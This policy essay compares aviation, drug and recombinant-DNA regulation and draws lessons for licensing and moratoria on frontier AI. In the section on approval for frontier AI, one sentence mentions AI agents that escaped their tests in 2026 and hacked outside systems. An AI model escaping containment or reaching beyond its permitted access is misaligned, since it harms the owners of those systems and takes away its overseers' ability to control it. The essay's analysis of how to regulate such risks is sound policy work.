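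Accident investigation is harder to separate from certification because each makes the other more useful. In 1954 two British Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight although the design was certified. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and varied the pressure until the metal cracked, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the cabin. Certification had missed this hazard, but regulators could then require every manufacturer to test for it. After an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in 1974, killing 92 people, the FAA ordered airlines within weeks to fit devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Without a regulator, the lessons from one company's crash might have reached its rivals slowly or not at all.

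It is impossible to say what percentage each cause contributed, but the record best supports a combination of mandatory standards, independent investigation and improving technology. It gives little support to the view that approval before release is enough.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it has long delegated some of the work to manufacturers' employees. A system that took full effect in 2009 let large manufacturers choose these employees themselves. Decades of falling accident rates made this look reasonable.

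Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a misfire within seconds, so it did not classify the failure as catastrophic. The rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe therefore did not stop the design.

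The software contributed to a crash in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash. The 737 was a mature product, but the long safety record of earlier versions was little evidence that the new software was safe.

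In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each employee who does delegated work, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical software. It also restricted delegation for new critical features until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions behind them. Congress and the FAA have since loosened some duties. In 2022 Congress exempted two unfinished versions of the MAX from a new standard for cockpit alerts, in exchange for other safety improvements. In 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for its own aircraft. In June 2026 the FAA proposed changes to the standards for large aeroplanes that it described as "both deregulatory and relieving". The changes would reduce the need for special conditions and exemptions, and the FAA expects them to make certification cheaper.

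### Relief for small aircraft

Duties on the makers of small aircraft have mostly loosened since the 1990s. American output of private and business aircraft fell from nearly 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, and manufacturers blamed the cost of lawsuits over old planes. In 1994 Congress barred most claims against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. People injured on the ground can still sue, as can other victims if the manufacturer hid a defect from the FAA. Cessna resumed production of small piston-engined planes, and the industry's output rose to about 2,800 in 2000. That was still well below the 1978 level, so lawsuits were probably not the main cause of the decline.

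This relief would fail the infant-industry tests, because it went to an old, shrinking industry. A better justification is that a dangerous flaw in an aircraft's design usually becomes apparent within 18 years. Maturity here means that the harms are known, which supports a lighter duty on the manufacturer.

The FAA then made its standards for small aeroplanes less prescriptive. Since 2017 they have specified the result a design must achieve, and manufacturers may use methods that industry committees have agreed on. In 2025 the FAA widened the category of light aircraft that need no type certificate because the manufacturer declares that they meet industry standards. For most of these aircraft, it replaced the weight limit of 1,320 pounds with a limit on stalling speed, the lowest speed at which the wings can hold the aircraft up. The weight limit had discouraged manufacturers from adding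 stronger structures and safety equipment.

Much of this relief covers pilots who choose the aircraft and bear most of the risk themselves. Airline passengers have less choice and know less about the aircraft, and the rules protecting them have remained much stricter.

### The learning period for crewed spaceflight

Private spaceflight began under lighter rules. In 2004 SpaceShipOne became the first privately built craft to carry a person into space, and later that year Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) explains that the Act created an eight-year "learning period" during which the FAA could not propose most rules on the safety of the people on board.

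The exemption is narrower than its supporters and critics sometimes suggest. The FAA still licenses launches and re-entries to protect the public, and it sets training and medical requirements for crew. Companies must tell passengers about the risks in writing, including that the government has not certified the vehicle, and passengers sign a waiver of claims. The FAA may also restrict a design or practice that has caused a serious injury or a dangerous near miss.

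Congress has extended the learning period seven times. The dates come from the Congressional Research Service's 2025 report, except for the date of the sixth extension, which comes from a 2024 edition.

| Year of law | End of the learning period |
|---|---|
| 2004 | October 2012 |
| 2012 | October 2015 |
| 2015 | October 2023 |
| 2023 | January 2024 |
| 2023 | March 2024 |
| 2024 | May 2024 |
| 2024 | January 2025 |
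| 2024 | January 2028 |

The exemption was originally set for eight years and will thus have lasted more than 23. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) confirms that, as of November 2026, it was still due to end in 2028. The last extension was part of a defence bill and did not require further FAA reports on the industry's progress.

One reason for the early extensions is that there had been few flights to learn from. Only 15 commercial flights carried people under an FAA licence or permit from 2004 to 2020, and 27 did so between January 2021 and June 2024. Congress had used years to measure the technology's maturity, although knowledge depended on how many flights took place.

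### The SpaceShipTwo accident

On 31 October 2014 a test flight of SpaceShipTwo, a tourist craft built by Scaled Composites for Virgin Galactic, broke up over California. The co-pilot had unlocked part of the tail too early, and the forces on that part moved it out of position. The co-pilot died, and the pilot was badly hurt.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause was Scaled's failure to protect against a single human error. The 737 MAX had a similar weakness, since one faulty sensor could start the sequence that led to a crash. Scaled, a young company under light rules, and Boeing, an old one under strict rules, both misjudged how people would behave in the cockpit.

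SpaceNews reported that the investigators also criticised the FAA's space office for rushing to approve the test permit without properly scrutinising safety. The accident gave the FAA the power to regulate despite the learning period, but it issued no new rules, and the investigators had not recommended any. A law that allows a regulator to act after an accident therefore does not guarantee that it will, even when someone has died.

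### Whether to end the learning period

By May 2025 no passenger had died on an American commercial spaceflight. The SpaceShipTwo crash was the only catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital flights, a rate of 2.8%. That is about 18,000 times the accident rate of American airlines in 2023, but the sample is so small that the true risk could plausibly be from under 0.1% to about 14%. None of the roughly 15 orbital flights failed catastrophically, but that is too few to rule out a considerable risk.

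Supporters of the learning period think this is too little experience to write good rules. In 2023 the operators on the FAA's advisory committee unanimously called the period crucial, and the committee thought flights might take decades to become routine enough for regulation. A SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze designs before companies had found safer ones. This uses the lock-in argument against early regulation, and it has some force when the vehicles differ as much as a winged rocket plane and a capsule. The Alliance for Space Development's *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent* calls for at least eight more years.

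In the same year, the FAA said that it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. The research organisation RAND recommended letting the moratorium expire in an assessment that Congress had ordered. It did not find that the moratorium itself had helped companies develop voluntary standards or prepare for regulation. Companies were sometimes reluctant to share lessons from mishaps for fear of helping competitors. Industry groups want standards to come before regulation, but the FAA suspects that companies write few standards because no regulation is coming.

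The two sides also lack an agreed test of the industry's readiness. The FAA published indicators in 2017, such as the number of suppliers and how widely companies share safety data, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the FAA set no measurable targets for them. Without targets, nobody can show whether the industry is ready, so the two sides repeat the same argument each time the exemption is due to expire.

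Rules would take time to write even if the period ended on schedule. The FAA had expected final rules to take effect around April 2028 if the period ended in January 2025. A similar delay after January 2028 would mean 2031. Some supporters of earlier regulation warn that a fatal accident in the meantime could lead Congress to demand hurried rules. Changes to public-safety rules are moving faster. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports proposals on aborted flights and re-entry risks, with a wider overhaul of licensing planned for 2027.

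The case for starting to write rules looks stronger to me on its merits, though my reading of the evidence would be out of place in law.

The FAA could start with duties that do not dictate a vehicle's design, such as reporting mishaps, and wait to set requirements for particular vehicles until more of them have flown.

### From spaceflight to AI

Thierer proposed a learning period for AI in 2024 and was the first to do so, according to *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Lichfield, 2025). In testimony to Congress that June, he asked for a moratorium on new AI-specific agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes (Thierer, 2024). *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025) cited the 2004 spaceflight law and a 1998 moratorium on certain internet taxes as precedents. Thierer used both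 again in May 2025 to support a proposed suspension of state AI laws. Neither precedent ended on schedule, and Congress made the tax moratorium permanent in 2016.

Stout (2025) makes the argument most fully in *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation*. Stout points out that SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic all grew during the learning period, and that general laws on fraud, discrimination and product liability would still apply to AI. The International Center for Law & Economics, where Stout works, likewise calls the 2004 law a "successful precedent".

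The growth of these companies is weak evidence for the exemption. Much of SpaceX's business is launching satellites, which passenger safety rules would not affect. The company's crewed spacecraft, the most successful private one, also had to meet a strict safety standard, though by contract rather than regulation. To carry NASA's astronauts, a company must show that its design has no more than an estimated 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew.

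The spaceflight law also relaxes duties mainly towards people who have agreed in writing to take the risk, and keeps licensing to protect everyone else. An equivalent for AI might relax duties towards informed users while keeping prior approval for models that could seriously harm outsiders. Thierer's moratorium would block new licensing systems even for those models. Lichfield wants a narrower moratorium that covers only rules on developers and lets states experiment with rules on how people use AI. Those experiments would produce useful evidence, but states still couldn't make developers address dangers that come from the model itself.

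### Certification and demand for AI

Aviation supports the claim that early rules can build demand for a young industry's products, at least when customers fear a product and cannot judge its safety. Chatbots attracted hundreds of millions of users without any certificate, so consumer demand for AI does not seem to depend on one. Hospitals, banks and their insurers may be more like the airline passengers of 1926, and a credible certificate could persuade them to buy from a developer they do not know. But this reasoning applies only to harms that worry the buyer, so a duty to test whether a model could help someone else build a weapon needs a different justification.

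Aircraft certification also relies on slow product cycles. A new airliner takes years to certify and may stay in service for decades, whereas an AI model would be out of use before a five-year review ended. Regulators could instead approve a developer's testing methods and safety procedures, much as the FAA approves a factory, and examine individual models only when they have important new abilities. The 737 MAX shows the danger of deciding too casually that a change is minor.

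Finally, a plane crash is visible and local. Investigators can recover the wreckage and the flight recorder, and the FAA can ground the remaining aircraft before the same fault causes another crash. A flaw in an AI model may slightly harm thousands of people who never learn that the same flaw affected them all, and no regulator can withdraw every copy of a model whose weights are public. Law and engineering account for some of this difference. Flight recorders became standard on airliners because regulators required them, and a legislature could require AI developers to keep records of what their systems did and give them to independent investigators after a serious incident.

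## Medicines: rules tightened by disasters, then partly relaxed

American aviation companies asked Congress for safety rules, but the drug industry fought hard against the bill that became the Drug Amendments of 1962. Congress passed that law, and an earlier one in 1938, only after drugs had killed or maimed people. From 1992 the government sped up approval and accepted less evidence for some drugs. Economists have studied the 1962 law closely and estimated what its stricter rules cost.

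### From labels to proof of safety

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 prohibited adulterated drugs and some kinds of false labelling, but it did not require companies to test a new drug or seek permission to sell it. By the 1930s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced the Act, had assembled an exhibit of harmful and useless products that were still legal. According to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, these included a radium tonic that slowly killed its users and a worthless treatment for diabetes. A bill to replace the Act spent five years in Congress without passing.

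In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, recounts that the company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of this "Elixir Sulfanilamide" but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the product, and they recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. They could seize it only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol, and the sale would have been legal if the company had called it a "solution".

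The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could go ahead. The disaster revived a stalled bill and led legislators to add the section on new drugs.

The elixir is good evidence for a duty to test. A few animal experiments would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. Massengill had a strong commercial reason to avoid poisoning its customers but still did not check. The case is less useful for judging tests that take years and might find nothing.

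### Thalidomide and proof of effectiveness

The 1962 law began with hearings on drug prices, which Senator Estes Kefauver opened in 1959. A former drug company executive testified that some of the company's products did not work. The FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian John Swann, describes how one company advertised a nitroglycerin product by citing a favourable medical article about a different form of the drug. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961, but the industry, the American Medical Association and many researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first.

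Meanwhile, a company had applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale abroad. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer in charge, thought the evidence was more testimonials than rigorous clinical results. She returned the application before the 60 days ran out and kept asking for more data, despite pressure from the company. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Thalidomide caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide, but only about 17 in the United States.

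Kefauver's staff leaked the story of Kelsey's resistance to the *Washington Post* in July 1962, and President Kennedy signed the law in October. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA had 180 days to decide, and a company could no longer sell a drug just because the agency had missed a deadline. Before testing a drug on people, companies also had to submit results from animal tests and a plan for the human trials.

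Requiring proof of effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative and which the 1938 safety rule had already kept off the American market. The new rules on trials were more relevant to the disaster, because the company had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called an investigation. Those doctors gave it to 15,000 to 20,000 patients, and about ten of the American cases came from this distribution.

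*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes a common account of how regulation arises, in which a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond. Both drug laws fit this account, but in each case a bill already existed. The elixir disaster changed the bill's contents, while the thalidomide disaster increased support for a bill that was largely about something else. The contents of a law passed after a disaster may therefore depend heavily on what legislators happened to have already drafted.

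### Peltzman's estimate of the harm

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an influential study of the 1962 law. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active compound no company has sold before, and other new drugs, which combine existing compounds. The figures are yearly averages:

| Period | New chemical entities | Other new drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
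| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

Peltzman estimated how the number of new chemical entities had responded to demand between 1948 and 1962, using measures such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then used this relationship to forecast how many would have appeared after 1962 without the law. The forecast was far higher than the actual number, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

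He also estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients, beyond the price they would have paid. In a book published a year after the study, he put this loss at $300–400 million a year. Weaker competition cost patients another $50 million by raising the price of existing drugs. Patients saved less than $100 million by not buying ineffective drugs. The net loss was $250–350 million a year, or about 6% of drug sales.

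James Jondrow had concluded in a 1972 doctoral thesis that the law's benefits comfortably exceeded its costs. He and Peltzman found similar levels of use of ineffective drugs before 1962. They disagreed mainly because Jondrow did not count the effective drugs that companies never introduced. Resolving the dispute therefore depends on how many such drugs there were and whether the law was why companies did not introduce them.

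The FDA at first replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed roughly constant. This was hard to check because the agency's assessments disagreed. In 1971 it counted 21 important drugs among those introduced in 1959, but by 1974 it counted 4. Sales data do not support the FDA's reply. New chemical entities introduced in 1957–61 made up 20% of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced in 1967–71 made up 5.5% at the end of theirs. Their share of sales thus fell at least as steeply as their number. But sales are an imperfect guide to medical value, because a vital drug for a rare disease may sell very little.

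Peltzman thought that at most about 10% of the new chemical entities introduced before 1962 were ineffective. The 1962 law also ordered a review of drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 for safety alone, and by 1984 reviewers had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. The figures are not directly comparable, because the review covered combinations as well as new compounds, but its results do suggest that doctors were prescribing many medicines that did not work.

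Peltzman recommended returning to the rules in force before 1962, when companies already had to show that a drug was safe. His study is therefore evidence against a second layer of approval, but it provides little evidence on whether the first was worthwhile. A few years of data also cannot show how many rare disasters the stricter law prevented.

### The comparison with Britain

If anything else reduced the number of new drugs after 1962, Peltzman's method attributes that reduction to the law. Researchers may have already made the easiest discoveries, and better safety science may have made testing more expensive. Thalidomide also made companies and doctors more cautious, which would have reduced the number of new drugs even without the law.

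Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, used Britain to separate these causes. British companies faced the same scientific problems and the same fright over thalidomide, but Britain did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. For each country, they divided the number of new drugs discovered and introduced there by the industry's research spending about five years earlier:

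| Period | United States: new drugs per $1 million of research | Britain: new drugs per $1 million of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

From 1960–61 to 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues assumed that without the 1962 law, American productivity would have declined at the British rate of about 15% a year. On that assumption, the law multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3. The law's effect was more than a third of the total increase, and other causes could explain most of the rest.

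They also found that American productivity, measured as the number of drugs per dollar of research, had been falling by about 10% a year before 1960. This is the best support for the objection that the decline began before the law, although the yearly number of new chemical entities was still rising slightly until 1962.

Grabowski and colleagues tried to keep their estimate low. Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in the United States had to satisfy the FDA, so regulation probably caused part of the British decline too. But the comparison could also make the estimate too high, because it includes only two years of British data from before the American law, and any problem that affected only American companies would look like an effect of the law. Some reassurance comes from the early 1970s, when Britain tightened its own rules and British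 productivity fell faster than American productivity.

The burden seems to have been heavier for smaller companies. The number of American firms introducing at least one new chemical entity fell from 51 in 1957–61 to 23 in 1967–71. In Britain the number fell only from 48 in 1962–66 to 44 in 1967–71.

So the 1962 law probably made new drugs much more expensive to develop, though it did not cause the whole decline. It is less certain whether the law did net harm, because part of the extra money went to trials from which doctors learned which drugs worked.

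### Faster approval and conditional approval

The FDA had good reason to approve drugs slowly. In the 1970s its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings on approvals were too frequent to count. Patients harmed by an approved drug can be identified, but those who would have benefited from a delayed drug usually never know it. The average time to approve a new drug rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

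The AIDS epidemic made the harm from slow drug approvals visible, because patients knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for. More than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the FDA agreed to target dates for its decisions. It now usually has 6 to 10 months to review an application. The fees shortened the wait without changing what a company had to prove, although critics worry that the FDA depends on money from the industry it regulates.

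In the same year the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which did change the evidence required. A company with a drug for a serious disease may rely on a surrogate measure, an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. A cancer drug might win approval because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must usually then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA had already tried a similar arrangement when it released L-dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, on condition that the manufacturers monitor a set number of patients.

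Once a company is selling a drug, it has less reason to hurry a trial that might end those sales. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs that fail.

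The FDA has since moved towards accepting less evidence before approval. In November 2025 its leaders described a new route for treatments tailored to patients with very rare diseases. A plausible biological mechanism and good results in a few patients could replace a conventional trial, which may be impossible when so few people have the disease. In February 2026 they said the default for new drugs would become one strong trial with supporting evidence, instead of the two trials the FDA had traditionally expected. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance in two independent trials. The supporting evidence therefore has to provide much of the protection against useless drugs that the second trial gave.

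Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, finds large gains from two other relaxations. After Congress renewed generic-drug fees in 2017 and the barriers to producing generics fell, more manufacturers entered the market and prices dropped. This discouraged some innovation, but the benefit to consumers was greater. Fast approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 improved health and helped the economy recover. The vaccine case mostly supports faster approval rather than less testing, since the companies still ran randomised trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Mulligan adds that patients waiting for an approved treatment often turn to unapproved ones that may be unsafe, a harm that studies of the FDA tend to leave out.

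### Evidence that buyers cannot produce themselves

Approval can also help the industry that has to obtain it. Suppose a drug raises the proportion of patients who recover from 60% to 70%. A doctor who gives it to 20 patients will on average see 14 recover instead of 12, a difference that chance could easily produce. A trial needs about 700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. No patient and few doctors could run a trial that size, and both have reason to distrust a company that reports only its favourable results.

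This distrust can drive good products out of the market. Suppose half of new drugs work, and a drug is worth $100 to a patient if it works and nothing otherwise. Patients who cannot tell which drugs work will pay at most $50. A company with an effective drug that costs $70 to supply cannot sell it profitably, although at a price between $70 and $100 both sides would gain. If a trustworthy test identifies the drugs that work, the company can charge up to $100, so the test is worth having if it costs less than $30 per patient.

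A government could provide this evidence without controlling sales, by requiring companies to run trials and publish the results, then leaving doctors to choose. Approval goes further by banning the sale of products that fail. The ban is easiest to justify if buyers would ignore or misunderstand the results, or if the product endangers people who did not buy it. The second reason applies much more to an AI model that could help someone design a contagious pathogen than to most medicines, whose side effects fall mainly on the patient.

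### Approval for frontier AI

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell consider the "pitfalls and plausibility" of approval for frontier AI. *Certified Safe*, published the same month, sets out a detailed scheme based mainly on aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before training a model above a computing threshold, and this would depend on its security measures and its forecast of the model's capabilities. The developer and regulator would then agree on requirements and tests during training, much as an aircraft manufacturer and the FAA do, and the regulator could later order an approved model withdrawn.

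The scheme has several advantages. Few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could examine each model closely. Developers know much more about their models than customers or officials do, and approval would give them a reason to share what they know. But the comparison with medicines fails in at least three ways.

A drug trial has an endpoint, the result that will count as success. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, explains that FDA staff and the manufacturer agree on endpoints suited to the disease. For a blood pressure drug, the endpoint might be the number of strokes over five years. Testers can measure how well an AI model answers questions about dangerous pathogens, but no agreed score shows that millions of people can safely use it. *Certified Safe* lists choosing requirements, and experiments that would reliably show they are met,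 among the main obstacles to its proposal.

AI products also change after release. Every pill of an approved drug contains the same compound, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools within weeks. Requiring a new review for every change would delay improvements and security fixes, while requiring none would soon leave the regulator relying on tests of an earlier version of the product.

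The other difference is that AI can do harm before anyone applies to sell it. A spy could steal a model's weights from the developer, or the developer could use a dangerous model internally. *Certified Safe* would therefore require permission before training. The 1962 drug law similarly extended the FDA's control to clinical trials, but a trial exposes a limited number of known patients, whereas the AI agents that escaped their tests in 2026 hacked outside systems.

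Later critics have focused on delay and political abuse. In 2026, a White House adviser suggested that developers might have to prove advanced models safe "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published afterwards in the newsletter Out of Control, points out that a typical drug takes 10–15 years to develop, while AI models often last only 10–15 months. Most of those years go on research and trials, so the comparison exaggerates the delay that approval would cause. But even a review of 6 to 10 months would use up much of a model's commercial life. The article also argues that delaying a general-purpose model could hold back work across the economy, and that large companies would handle the paperwork better than small ones. The American record after 1962 lends some support to this last point.

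The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also opposes FDA-style approval for AI. But in July 2026 it argued that the government's informal vetting of models was in some ways worse, because developers did not know what standard they had to meet and had no clear way to appeal. A statutory process would at least require officials to publish their reasons.

Accelerated approval may suit AI better than ordinary approval. A regulator could let a developer release a model to a limited number of users after early tests, on condition that it monitors them and reports what it finds before expanding access. The 2022 reform suggests that the monitoring should start before the release and that the regulator needs a quick way to withdraw approval. This could work only for a model that stays on the developer's servers.

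## Genetic engineering: strict rules that were relaxed as evidence came in

The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 followed deaths and injuries. Genetic engineers asked for restrictions before their technique had hurt anyone, and the US government removed most of them within about six years. European law on genetically modified crops also started strict, and mostly became stricter over the next quarter century.

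Scientists usually put recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, into a host cell, often a bacterium. The host copies the new DNA as it multiplies and may make something useful, such as human insulin.

### From a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, traces the rules to a 1973 research conference. Biologists there worried that someone might accidentally make a harmless bacterium cause a highly infectious disease, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risk. In July 1974 an Academy committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to put off the experiments that worried it most, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics. The request had no legal force, but researchers seem to have respected it.

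In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most work should resume behind suitable barriers. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommends that protection be "greater at the beginning" and change as methods improve and estimates of the risk change. It matches four levels of risk with four sets of precautions:

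| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | Safety cabinets, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, weakened host bacteria |
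| High | Making an organism that might cause severe disease | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts |

The scientists wanted to defer a few experiments, including those with genes from highly dangerous pathogens. They had the most confidence in biological barriers, meaning host bacteria that cannot survive outside the laboratory.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the affected research in the United States, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a laboratory built for epidemic pathogens. They banned roughly the same experiments that the Asilomar scientists had wanted to defer, as well as any deliberate release of a modified organism into the environment.

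At first, only researchers with NIH funding had to follow the guidelines. Other federal agencies soon imposed them on their own grant holders. Companies and privately funded laboratories remained free to ignore them, although Johnson reports that most of the industry chose to comply.

### The evidence that the early fears were exaggerated

Most recombinant DNA experiments used K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. When volunteers swallowed K-12, it disappeared from their intestines within days. Infectious disease specialists thought it very unlikely that anyone could turn such a weak organism into an epidemic pathogen. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss built an even weaker version, which needed chemicals that are scarce outside the laboratory and died on contact with bile.

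NIH scientists also tested the danger directly. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin's team put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect them. The result was evidence against one of the main fears, that bacteria would become an efficient new way to spread viral disease, though it didn't cover every virus or host.

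Meanwhile, nobody is known to have fallen ill from a recombinant organism. A few years without a known illness under strict containment could mean that the organisms were harmless, or that they were dangerous and the containment worked. The studies of K-12 were more informative because they showed why an escape would probably do little damage.

### Why the first revision took thirty months

Within six months of the guidelines' publication, Donald Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, thought they needed revision, but they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he regrets that the molecular biologists who drafted them did not consult more experts on infection.

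NIH had promised frequent revisions without creating a procedure for making them. Federal environmental law required a long impact statement, which took until October 1977. Opponents also filed lawsuits, including one to stop the Rowe–Martin experiment, which was designed to test whether the danger was real. In March 1978 a judge refused to block it. By then NIH had published a proposed revision and held a public hearing, but its parent department wanted another round of comments and another hearing.

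The revised guidelines finally took effect in January 1979, and further changes came much faster:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Exempted many experiments judged harmless, reduced containment for others and created a procedure for revision |
| January 1980 | Reduced containment for many K-12 experiments and let many researchers notify only a local safety committee |
| November 1980 | Reduced containment and notification duties again |
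| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Replaced the remaining bans with prior review, but kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

Johnson estimated that about 80% of studies used K-12, so the 1981 change probably exempted about that share of experiments. That year, the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. NIH's advisory committee, which by then included more members from outside biology, voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory.

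The procedure adopted in 1979 probably contributed as much to this progress as new evidence did. Anyone could propose a change. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting, the committee gave its advice, and the director decided. NIH did not revise the rules in the first thirty months. In the forty months after the first revision, it made four more.

NIH could lower the containment levels by itself because Congress had not written them into a statute. Members introduced twelve bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, with proposals ranging from licences for laboratories to a complete moratorium. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Without a statute, however, private companies had no federal duty to follow the rules.

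### What the rules cost scientists and companies

The guidelines delayed some research. Scientists needed NIH's approval for every change to a project under way, partly because they had insisted on central decisions instead of local committees. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, added its own moratorium of about seven months on the riskier experiments. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to work with the human insulin gene took its experiment to a high-containment laboratory at a British military site.

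Genentech, founded in 1976 a few months before NIH issued the guidelines, won that race. With academic partners, it got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and the FDA approved the product in 1982. The team built the insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines restricted far less than copying the gene from human cells. The rules may therefore have influenced which method succeeded, but they did not stop the first biotechnology companies from raising money or reaching the market.

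It is harder to say whether the industry would have grown faster without the guidelines. Grabowski and colleagues could compare two countries' drug industries, but here there is no obvious unregulated country to use as a comparison, because Britain adopted its own controls at about the same time. Companies that followed the guidelines also benefited from them, because they could tell nervous neighbours and investors that they met the federal standard. Having a standard also weakened the case for harsher local laws.

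### American and European rules for crops

Field trials raised a problem that containment could not solve, because crops have to be grown outdoors to be useful. In June 1986 the White House decided that existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests were enough to regulate biotechnology. In principle, agencies would judge a product by its characteristics and intended use, regardless of how it was made.

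The Department of Agriculture did not follow this principle strictly. Its rules covered a modified plant if the developer had used genetic material from a plant pest, and the most common tool for inserting genes was a soil bacterium that counts as one. Whether a plant was regulated therefore still depended partly on the method. But the department lifted its controls on one crop after another once it was satisfied that each posed no pest risk, and American farmers planted these crops widely from 1996.

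The European Community chose a process-based law in 1990. A plant needed special authorisation because of how its developer had made it, even if a conventionally bred plant had similar traits. European governments then added to the burden:

- From the late 1990s to 2004 they blocked almost all new approvals.
- In 2001 they agreed a stricter directive, with compulsory monitoring and approvals that expire after ten years.
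- In 2003 they added rules on labelling and tracing.
- In 2015 they let each country ban cultivation on its own territory, and more than half did so for at least part of it.

European farmers have grown only one modified crop on any scale, an insect-resistant maize. Europe still imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed, so the law has restricted growing these crops much more than using them.

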